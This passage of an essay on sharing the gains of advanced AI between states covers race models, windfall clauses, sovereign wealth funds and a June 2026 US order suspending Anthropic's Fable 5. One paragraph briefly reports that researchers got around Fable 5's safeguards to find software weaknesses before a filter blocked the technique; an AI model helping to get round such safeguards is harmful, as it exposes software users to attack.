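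These results depend heavily on how badly the loser does. If AI services spread so well through ordinary trade that the loser still ended up with 1,000 units, the favourite would accept an even split only if its chance of winning were about 70 percent or lower. If optimists about the spread of AI are right, the case for a deal is therefore weaker, because both the favourite and its rival would have less reason to insure against losing.

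Early deals also carry a risk, because governments would be signing away things they don't yet understand. Moorhouse recalls that in the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country with urgent debts might sell its claim on future AI profits in the same way. Moorhouse suggests limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel deals that were plainly unwise when made.

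### Races in which the winner has to share

Drexler and Moorhouse compare final outcomes. Economists have also modelled the race itself to see whether a sharing rule would make the competitors more careful.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on a well-known model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The firm with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everybody. For each firm, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 1, a firm is indifferent between a rival's safe win and a disaster.

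Suppose one firm leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can draw level by choosing *s* − 0.2. Drawing level is worth *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while staying behind is worth 0.5*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* is 0.4, so the leader can raise its safety only to that level, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it went higher, the rival would lower its own safety to overtake it.

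Now suppose both firms have pledged half of the prize to good causes and value each donated unit at 0.6. Winning safely is worth 0.8, and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.55 instead of 0.5. The rival has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.64, which reduces the chance of disaster to 36 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51, despite the donation. If the firms pledge about 71 percent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe, and its payoff rises to 0.71.

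Sharing does not help in every version of the model. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without sharing only loses by giving money away. In the example, no pledge would benefit a leader that valued the good causes at less than about 0.29. Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, either because there are more competitors or because they are more hostile.

Bova and colleagues also asked whether a firm would regret an early pledge once it knew it was ahead. It would usually prefer to give away less but would rarely want to scrap the pledge, because the pledge also keeps its rivals careful. But once a firm has won the race, it no longer needs its rivals to be careful, and Bova and colleagues concede that it may be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

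Between states, the most likely recipient of a promised share is the rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states deciding when to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy pays the cost of development and takes most of the prize, while the second gets a share *S*. If the AI proves unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. A state deploys as soon as being first is better than being second. Because the catastrophe is equally bad for a state whether it is first or second, its size doesn't affect that decision, and the states may deploy even when they expect to end up worse off.

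Say that development costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each state 10, and deployment now has a 20 percent chance of causing one. With no sharing, a state deploys once the prize is worth 1.25. For the two states together, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 6.25. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe, *D* its cost to each state and *I* the cost of development. The smallest share for the second state that prevents premature deployment is then

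*S* = *rD* / (*I* + 2*rD*)

In the example, the required share is 40 percent. If the loss from the catastrophe were only 1, a share of 14 percent would be enough, and if it were 100, the share would have to be 49 percent. The share never needs to reach half, because at half neither state would gain by going first. The state that did so would pay for the development and get no more of the prize than its rival.

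Tan's shares are far larger than the minimum of 0.1 percent of the total that Moorhouse's weaker power would accept if it had a one-in-four chance of winning. They differ because Moorhouse's deal fixes each country's share in advance, whoever develops advanced AI first. Under Tan's rule, the first to deploy still gets more, so a state that has accepted the rule may keep racing for the larger share. Fixing shares by country would remove that incentive, which taxing the winner would only reduce.

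Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies all need an enforcer and no authority above states can fill that role, which is the commitment problem again. Tan does show that sharing could make inspections more useful. If each side could see the other's progress, both could relax while they were far from finishing, but a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. A guaranteed share would give it less reason to do that.

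It is harder to say how much slower a race might become. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research to make their AI more capable. In the main scenario, the prize for winning makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. The companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the prize makes up only a quarter, those figures fall to about 8 percent and 49 percent. If the prize no longer depends on speed at all, they fall to 0.3 percent and 12 percent.

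A common speed limit does better still, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, because even without a prize each company considers only a third of the danger its speed creates. The 75 percent figure is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the direction of these results is informative. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, competition for the prize explains a smaller part of the danger, so sharing the prize could achieve less.

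In some models, developers hold back even without a sharing rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, and find that greater danger makes it easier to sustain an outcome in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Greater danger has no such effect in Tan's model, because each state decides only once whether to deploy and holding back doesn't protect it. If governments could observe and respond to each other's moves over several years, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do, they might depend less on a promised share.

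*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, both states would choose to pause under a wider range of conditions if the winner's advantage were smaller. The race is hardest to avoid when the two are almost level, since either might win by cutting corners. Moorhouse calculates that this is also when a deal offers the most.

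An agreement can still weaken after both sides join it. In Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries both gain by pausing, but each would gain by secretly carrying on. Their stock of chips grows during the pause, so a secret dash for the lead takes less time and deterring one requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement remains worthwhile for just under 19 months.

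A little evidence comes from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, while a player could earn at most 2.4 in a single round. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe move more often. A consolation prize might have made them less likely to do so, though people playing for tokens are weak evidence of how governments would behave.

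### Where the argument could fail

All the calculations about grabbing and early deals assume diminishing returns. After thousandfold growth, a government that valued every extra unit equally would grab 90 percent even at a 44 percent risk of conflict. In Moorhouse's example, an even chance at 10,000 units would be worth 5,000.5 to it, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get from an equal split, so it would have no reason to make a deal. If governments would otherwise fight over the outcome, there would again be some room for a deal, as in Fearon's model, but only as much as they would lose by fighting.

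Diminishing returns are plausible for spending on food, housing and medicine. They are less plausible for a government that wants to spread a religion or an ideology as widely as possible, or to settle other planets, since it could always use more resources. The value of military spending depends on how much military power the other side has.

The most common objection to Drexler's argument is what political scientists call the problem of *relative gains*. A state may refuse a deal that makes it richer if its rival would gain more. If governments cared only about their share of the total, growth in that total would not matter to them, and each could gain only what the other lost.

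Most governments probably care about both their own resources and their position relative to rivals. Suppose a government values each doubling of its ratio to its rival as much as each doubling of its own resources. After thousandfold growth, it would take a 29 percent risk of conflict to deter it from grabbing 90 percent, compared with 8 percent if it cared only about its own resources. In Moorhouse's example, two such governments would both accept an even split only if the odds of winning were between about 36 and 64 percent, instead of 8 and 92. That leaves much less room for a deal, and the room would disappear sooner as one side pulled ahead.

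Drexler replies that abundance makes differences in wealth easier to bear. In the talk's example, billionaires keep their place at the top by building starships, while the world's poor have only orbital spacecraft. That may answer the objection from envy, but Drexler recognises a more serious one, that other people may use their wealth against you. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* grants that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". It proposes defensive technology good enough to make a poorer country safe from a richer one, but leaves the details to further work. Without such defences, a country with 10 percent of an enormous total could be rich and still unable to protect itself from its neighbour.

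Sovereignty is a harder problem than relative wealth because it is difficult to divide. Bova and colleagues assume that the prize can be divided like money. For Chinese leaders who feared the fall of the Communist Party, 5,000 units would not replace an assurance that the Party would survive.

Moorhouse assumes the powers agree about the odds, but they may not. Two sides that were each 90 percent sure of winning the province could not agree on a split. In Moorhouse's example, however, two equally confident powers would each settle for 40 percent, because both would dread the one-in-ten chance of losing almost everything. If each were 95 percent sure, each would want 63 percent, and there would be no deal. Diminishing returns can therefore make up for considerable overconfidence, but not for near certainty.

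A disagreement about safety is harder to settle with money. Suppose, in the numerical version of Tan's model, that each state thinks its own AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. Each then expects to avoid a loss of 2, twice the cost of development, by deploying first. Even an equal split of the prize would not stop them from racing. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap" and notes that the heads of several American AI companies have justified their haste in similar terms.

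Finally, the models treat a country as one person. A president might choose to race at almost any odds if signing an even split would probably end their presidency and winning the race would keep them in power for decades, even though the citizens would be far better off with the deal. Conversely, a ruler who would not survive a defeat has more to lose than the country does and might settle for a smaller share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A promised share would change their minds only if they could accept it without appearing to have lost.

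## What a plan could offer: money, access, means of production and a say in decisions

Moorhouse's two powers divide 10,000 units of resources, but a real plan would have to offer things a government can recognise and use. Clare and colleagues follow AI through its production and find three kinds of benefit that a leading state or company could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and trained engineers; access to the finished systems; and the money those systems earn. They expect an effective plan to combine several.

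Governments that fear for their security may also want, for example, guarantees against attack, claims on resources that AI makes valuable, or a share of the power to decide what others do with AI. Recipients have to be able to use whatever they are offered, and they will wonder how easily the giver could take it back. The giver will worry about spreading dangerous capabilities.

### Money

Money is the easiest benefit to use. A government that receives part of the profits from AI can use the money to buy AI services, build roads or pay off debts, so Clare and colleagues think recipients may prefer cash to goods and services of the same value. Families in a Malawian village without electricity couldn't do much with a chatbot but could spend a cash payment on food or school fees.

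Somebody still has to decide who receives the money. If a foreign fund paid people directly, outsiders would decide how to divide a potentially enormous sum among a country's people. If it paid governments instead, officials might keep the money or use it to reward their supporters.

Money is not very dangerous in itself, although a government could spend it on chips or weapons. It is hard to take back once the recipient has spent it. Savings held abroad are less secure. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A promise to share the gains from advanced AI consists almost entirely of future payments, which are even easier to stop because a parliament can vote down next year's budget.

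### Access to AI systems

A country could instead receive access to AI systems. Most people would use them through an app. Programmers can also use an *application programming interface* (API) to connect their own software to a model that runs in somebody else's data centre. A hospital in Durban, for example, could build its own tool for reading scans without owning the model behind it.

AI users need electricity, a device, an internet connection and some skill. Clare and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent were online in 2023, and one study there put access at 47 percent in towns and 12 percent in the countryside. At the start of 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month would also have cost at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. A plan could subsidise access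 or set lower prices for poor countries, though customers elsewhere might pretend to live there to get the discount.

A model that can help doctors may also help someone attack a hospital's computers. Companies limit this danger through *structured access*, which lets people use a model without giving them enough access to copy it or remove its safeguards. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

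A company can also give different people different levels of access. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one new model in two versions, as described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small number of trusted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to help them defend software against hackers.

Open models give the user far more independence because they run on the user's own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

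*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a middle course in which the United States and its allies build advanced AI together. Users in member states could connect to the model directly, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state to serve local users. A licensed copy in South Africa could keep running even if the US government ordered American companies to stop serving the country, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

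### The cut-off of June 2026

Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access three days after the models became available. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

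The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software weaknesses. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

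The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public in the United States and abroad regained access to Fable 5 the next day. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, but partners abroad, and some in the United States, were still waiting on 30 June.

Foreign users of the public model therefore lost it for less than three weeks, and for no longer than Americans did. But they had no part in the settlement. Anthropic agreed to search for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about attempts at misuse, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government's letter allowed the controls to return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments, the technology site Noqta (2026)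 reported, so a hospital in Durban could have followed every rule and still lost the model again. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), American developers face the risk of such sudden suspensions until Congress acts.

The order hurt Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. That harm probably gave Washington a reason to end the order quickly, and the harm to the company may have been another. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the risk of a further shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. An order against a single country would harm the United States less, because a company can block most of that country's users by location without cutting off everyone else.

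Clare and colleagues warn that a government could use this leverage deliberately, by threatening to withdraw access unless the other country changed its policies. Nobody made such a demand in June 2026, but a government could make one with little more than a similar letter.

Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported that the shutdown alarmed European and Canadian leaders. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported that it set off a debate in India about building the country's own AI, with proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to use open models.

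### Resources for building AI

A country that wants AI nobody else can switch off needs the means to build it, or at least to run it. Clare and colleagues list these as compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. Each is of limited use without the others. Chips would sit idle without engineers to use them, and a country that lacks chips might well lose its engineers. Reportedly, only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there as of 2022.

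How easily a gift of compute can be withdrawn depends on where the chips are. With cloud computing, the recipient uses chips in someone else's data centre, so the giver can increase, reduce or end the gift at will. Several countries could also pool their chips in a shared centre, much as states pool money for particle physics at CERN. Chips in the recipient's country are hard to take back, but they need a data centre, a great deal of electricity and, after some years, replacement. A supplier can therefore withdraw the gift slowly by not sending new chips, and old ones might lose their value especially fast in a rapid transition to advanced AI.

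Making its own chips would give a country more independence, but it takes enormous investment and expertise that few countries have. Clare and colleagues think developing countries have a better chance of packaging and assembling chips or running data centres.

Sharing chips is also risky, because the same chips that help a university forecast the weather can help a government design weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that states may find it harder to coordinate on responsible use once many of them have large amounts of compute. Cloud companies could check what kinds of work their customers do, and chipmakers might eventually build controls into the chips themselves. But the recipient would then own chips that foreigners could monitor or restrict, which defeats much of the purpose of owning them.

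*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms, data and applications across borders, so that developing countries can skip stages of technological development. Whoever controlled these flows would also decide how long they lasted.

Nobody can take back shared knowledge or copied data. The risk of sharing them depends on the subject. Recordings of spoken Chichewa, the most common language in Malawi, could help a developer in Lilongwe build a better AI adviser for farmers and would hardly help anyone build a weapon. Instructions for training an advanced model are more dangerous. They are also most useful to countries that already have chips, so China could use them immediately, while Malawi could do little with them.

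### Combining access with safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most developed attempt to reconcile access with safety. It defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Because safety is part of the definition, giving a country a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon would not count as benefit sharing.

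Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes how this might work in practice, in recommendations for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. ("Global Majority" means countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West.) One proposal, inspired by India's public digital payment system, is a public stock of AI models, data and software connections that governments could adapt for health, farming and education. The models would be cheap to run and available in many languages, like N-ATLAS, an open model from Nigeria.

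Another proposal is modelled on the patent pools used in global health, where patent holders have shared their rights so that more manufacturers could make life-saving medicines. Owners of important AI techniques could do the same, with safeguards in the licences. Researchers led by the Global Majority would also study the effects of AI after people start using it, since many harms in poorer countries go unrecorded.

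This approach avoids much of the conflict between access and safety by openly sharing modest, useful systems that lack dangerous capabilities. It suits Malawi well because a small model that recognises crop diseases adds almost nothing to a weapon maker's abilities, and farmers could keep using it whatever the US government did.

It does much less for a government that fears a rival's monopoly on the most powerful systems, because those systems are the most likely to fail the safety test. Clare and colleagues doubt that developers could easily remove the capabilities that matter to national security from a general-purpose model, and think the remaining model might have limited value. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, by two contributors to the framework, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), observes that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.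 China already has capable open models, so a public stock of small ones would hardly affect its decisions.

### Security guarantees and claims in space

A worried nuclear power may care most about assurance that it will survive. The leading state could promise not to attack, or not to use AI to find and destroy the other side's nuclear weapons. Clare and colleagues consider a future in which the United States is extremely dominant in AI. The United States might then share some benefits with its rivals, under restrictions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with other countries.

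This kind of promise doesn't spread technology, but the recipient needs a way to check that the other side is keeping it. Satellites can photograph a new missile defence site, but they can't show whether an AI system inside a data centre is searching for submarines.

Guarantees are also easy to withdraw. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. The defensive technology Drexler hopes for would be harder to take away, because the weaker state would hold it. But it could be dangerous, because a missile shield also protects an attacker from retaliation.

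AI could also give value to resources that nobody can profitably use today. If robots could mine asteroids or collect solar power in orbit cheaply, a plan could give each country a claim on part of the proceeds before anyone knew how large those proceeds would be. The leading states would give up little now by agreeing to these claims, so the claims would suit the kind of early deal that Moorhouse recommends.

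The law on owning resources in space is unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, but a 2015 American law lets US citizens own the resources they extract. A country without rockets would have to lease its claim to one that had them. Giving every country its own rockets would be risky because they use much of the same technology as long-range missiles. But a country that held only a legal title would depend on spacefaring states to respect it, and they could ignore it without having to seize anything.

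### A share of power

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt writes of "sharing power" instead of just "sharing benefits" because many people and institutions seem to value power for its own sake and might reject a plan that offered only material gains, however large. *Sharing the AI Windfall* calls the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power "important, albeit fuzzy". Cheap medicine makes a country better off without giving it much influence over others, while a veto over the release of new AI systems gives it influence without making it much better off. Money and chips can provide both benefits and power, depending on how the recipient uses them.

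Even a government that cared only about material benefits would have a reason to want power, because it could use it to protect those benefits. In June 2026 the US government alone decided to cut off foreign users. If other governments had held votes on such decisions, they could have asked for evidence or a delay before those users lost access to the models.

Most countries start with almost no say in international decisions about AI. Clare and colleagues, who call giving countries a say "sharing governance", cite a United Nations count of membership in seven recent international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The G7 countries, seven rich democracies with about 9 percent of the world's people, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none.

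*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure laboratory, supported by many states, alongside a global moratorium. Countries that would otherwise have no part in the race would gain some influence over how AI develops. They would also receive products of the research, such as a cure for cancer, once the laboratory had checked that they were safe. Members might not see the research, so a state could share in decisions without learning how to build a dangerous system.

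A vote is of little use to a government whose officials can't judge what they are voting on, so recipient countries need their own specialists. Specialists who work inside the laboratory may also learn things their governments could use elsewhere. Votes can still have little effect if the state that hosts the data centres ignores them.

Power is harder to share than wealth because economic growth does not create more of it in the same way. Drexler argues that thousandfold growth would let everyone become far richer at once. But voting shares always total 100 percent, so one country can gain a larger share only if others lose some of theirs. The leading state may therefore be more willing to give up money than control, even though its rivals may want control more.

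### Why the safest benefits reassure least

The arrangements that prevent misuse of a shared benefit often also let the provider withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a terrorist from using it, but it can also block a hospital. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer block either of them. Similarly, a provider can cut off access to cloud computing more easily than it can take back chips it has delivered.

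Some givers want to be able to withdraw benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering countries access to safe technology as an incentive to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military uses. This incentive lasts only if the giver can withdraw access when a country breaks the rules. A country that follows the rules then has to trust the giver to judge its compliance honestly.

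The example of the province shows how much this risk matters. It yields 100 a year, and B can secure 40 a year by attacking before A becomes stronger. Suppose A instead offers B a benefit worth 50 a year that A can switch off, after which B gets only 15 a year. Let *s* be the chance that the benefit survives each year, including the first. Over ten years, war is worth 400 to B, and B expects peace to be worth

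150 + 35 × (*s* + *s*² + … + *s*¹⁰)

If A offers 50 a year, peace is worth more to B than war only if the chance that A withdraws the benefit is below about 6 percent a year. If A offers 70, B can accept a risk of about 15 percent. A can therefore make up for some doubt by offering more, but not for a great deal.

The risk of losing access will probably change from year to year. Clare and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. If so, a leading state would be most tempted to withdraw access during a rapid transition, when other countries most needed it.

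Some safe benefits are hard to revoke. A power line or an internet cable keeps working after relations sour, and the formula for a new drug can't be taken back once it is public. Clare and colleagues recommend starting on digital infrastructure immediately, partly because it carries little risk. Benefits like these could help Malawi a lot, but they would not protect China from an American decisive strategic advantage. The benefits that might protect China are either dangerous to give or easy to withdraw.

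| Benefit | What the giver hands over | What the recipient needs | Danger of spreading capabilities | How easily the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash or a share of profits | A fair way to distribute it | Low, unless spent on weapons or chips | Future payments easily; spent money hardly at all |
| Access through the provider's computers | Use of a model, but not its weights | Electricity, internet, devices, skills | Moderate; the provider can monitor and block users | Overnight |
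| Open models | The weights themselves | The same, plus chips to run them | Low for small models, high for the most advanced | Practically impossible |
| Cloud computing | Time on someone else's chips | Internet and engineers | Moderate; the provider can check their use | Overnight |
| Chips | Hardware on the recipient's soil | Data centres, plentiful electricity, engineers | High | Hard, except by refusing replacements |
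| Skills, data and training methods | Knowledge | Chips and jobs for engineers | Low for local data, high for advanced methods | Practically impossible |
| Power lines and internet cables | Basic infrastructure | Maintenance and devices | Low | Hard |
| Security guarantees | A promise, sometimes with defensive technology | A way to check compliance | None from a promise; some from the technology | Easily for a promise; harder for the technology |
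| Claims in space | A right to future resources | Rockets, or a tenant that has them | Low for the claim, high for rockets | Easily, by ignoring the claim |
| A share of power | Votes, vetoes or a role in a joint project | Specialists of its own | Low for votes, higher if staff see the research | Easily, if the giver controls the data centres |

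## Who would pay, and how the shares would be divided

A plan needs someone to provide the benefits and a rule for dividing them. AI companies could pledge part of their future profits. Governments could tax those companies or take shares in them. An international project could build advanced AI and give other countries a stake in the proceeds. People have drafted plans of each kind in some detail, and the plans differ greatly in how much would go to people abroad.

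### A promise made before the profits exist

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known plan for companies, proposes that AI companies commit by contract, in advance, to give away part of any *windfall*, meaning profits so large that only an economically transformative advance in AI could produce them. The rough threshold is yearly profits of 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned that much.

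The payment works like a progressive income tax, except that the brackets depend on world output. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share the company gives away | Its profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
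| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company gives away just under 10 percent of its profits. If 10 billion people shared the money equally, each would get about $49 a year.

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only existing company that would have owed anything. Apple's 2018 profits, about 0.06 percent of world output, were below the first threshold. The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity, and the 20 percent rate is slightly lower than the usual tax on company profits.

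The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how many companies share the profits. If five equal rivals earned the $5 trillion between them, each would owe 1 percent of $732 billion, and the total would drop from $488 billion to $37 billion. Competition would probably lower prices for customers, but a country counting on the payment would lose most of it.

The promise costs a company little while a windfall seems unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits every year from 2060. Using a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they put the present cost of its promise at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the company instead had an even chance of reaching those profits within five years, the promise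 would cost about $1.5 trillion at the same discount rate. A company that expects a windfall is therefore much less likely to sign.

The low initial cost also matters legally, because American directors must act in their company's interest and courts judge their decisions by what they could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, so that sum would have been absurd pay for its head, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

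### How a windfall could escape

A company that had signed could try to move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. The company could also sell its AI to an outsider, but the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the company would owe two-thirds of that under the clause. If it sold the AI for less, its shareholders would keep a third of the lower price, which is less than the $1 trillion they would have had by keeping the AI.

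Profits that a company never declares are a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company might spend money unnecessarily to keep its profits down, but that the contract must still allow sensible investment. During a rapid transition, a company might have excellent reasons to spend all its earnings on research and computing. It could then become enormously powerful while reporting little profit and owing almost nothing.

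One alternative is to base the payment on the total value of the company's shares, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe billions in a year when it made no profit. It could pay in shares instead of cash. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest it could create new shares for a charity once its profits or value passed a certain level.

Large payments under the clause would also come late. If world output were $120 trillion, a company that earned $1.08 trillion would be just below the windfall threshold and would owe only $9.6 billion, less than 1 percent of its profits. By the time it owed a large share, it might be powerful enough to defeat the contract in court or bribe officials. Long before the first large payment, a government that feared being left behind would probably have had to decide whether to act.

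Even a company that paid in full would keep control of its AI, and any shares it gave away would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues say they address who should benefit from advanced AI and leave aside who should control it.

### Taxes and public ownership

Governments could tax companies instead of waiting for them to volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax may be more legitimate than a private contract and harder to avoid. They object mainly because a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. They would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause if an independent body judged the tax good enough.

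How much a country could raise would also depend on the kind of tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how taxation should change as AI replaces human work. Taxes on labour raise most of the revenue now, taxes on consumption would take over once wages had mostly disappeared, and taxes on capital would become the main source of revenue in an economy centred on AGI. South Africa can tax the American AI services its residents buy, but as an importer of AI it would have little AI capital to tax.

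A government can also own part of the companies. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that earns it:

- Philanthropy gives people no control.
- A *universal basic income*, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives a little, because citizens can vote for the government that pays it.
- A *sovereign wealth fund*, which holds shares for the state, gives more. The state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves.
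- *Universal basic capital* gives citizens shares of their own.
- In the extreme case, each citizen would also have a "kill switch" for some of the machines and could turn them off, as workers do when they strike.

Some people favour the stronger forms because they doubt that states would keep supporting citizens whose work nobody needed. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

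That reassurance is weaker across borders. Pensioners can vote against a government that cuts their pensions, but a farmer in Malawi has no vote in the United States, so a basic income paid by the American government would give that farmer about as much control as philanthropy does. Malawi would be safer owning shares, because it could collect dividends without a new vote in Congress each year. The American government could still freeze them, however.

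### American funds for Americans

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company that took in more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. Half of any shares the company issued later would also go to the government. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations first.

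The government would take shares immediately, even if a company had not declared a profit or crossed a high threshold. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety ahead of the company's financial interests.

The fund is meant to pay out 5 percent of its market value each year. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could start at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The fund might struggle to raise the cash, because the bill rules out payments that would require it to sell shares. The companies would presumably have to pay it about $350 billion a year in dividends, and the same amount to their other shareholders, although many of these companies would rather spend the money on data centres.

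The U.S. Senate bill states that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity," but its payments would go to "the American people." If the same $350 billion went to everyone in the world, each person would receive a little over $40.

Other American proposals have a similar scope. The bill cites an OpenAI proposal for a public fund that would give "every citizen" a stake, and Elon Musk's call for cheques from the federal government. It also cites Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund to spread AI wealth more equitably, in words that don't specify which country's people would benefit. Vice President Vance has said President Trump supports giving the American people a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*.

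Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) calls it a "supercharged version" of ideas already under discussion in the Trump administration, so a smaller national fund is conceivable.

Such a fund could make it harder to share with other countries. If Americans were already receiving the $350 billion and Congress proposed giving a tenth of it to foreigners, each American would stand to lose about $100 a year and each foreigner would stand to gain about $4. If AI made the fund a hundred times larger, the same tenth would give each foreigner about $440 and still leave more than $90,000 for each American. Congress would probably find it easier to promise that tenth before Americans came to expect the whole amount.

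### Shares in an international project

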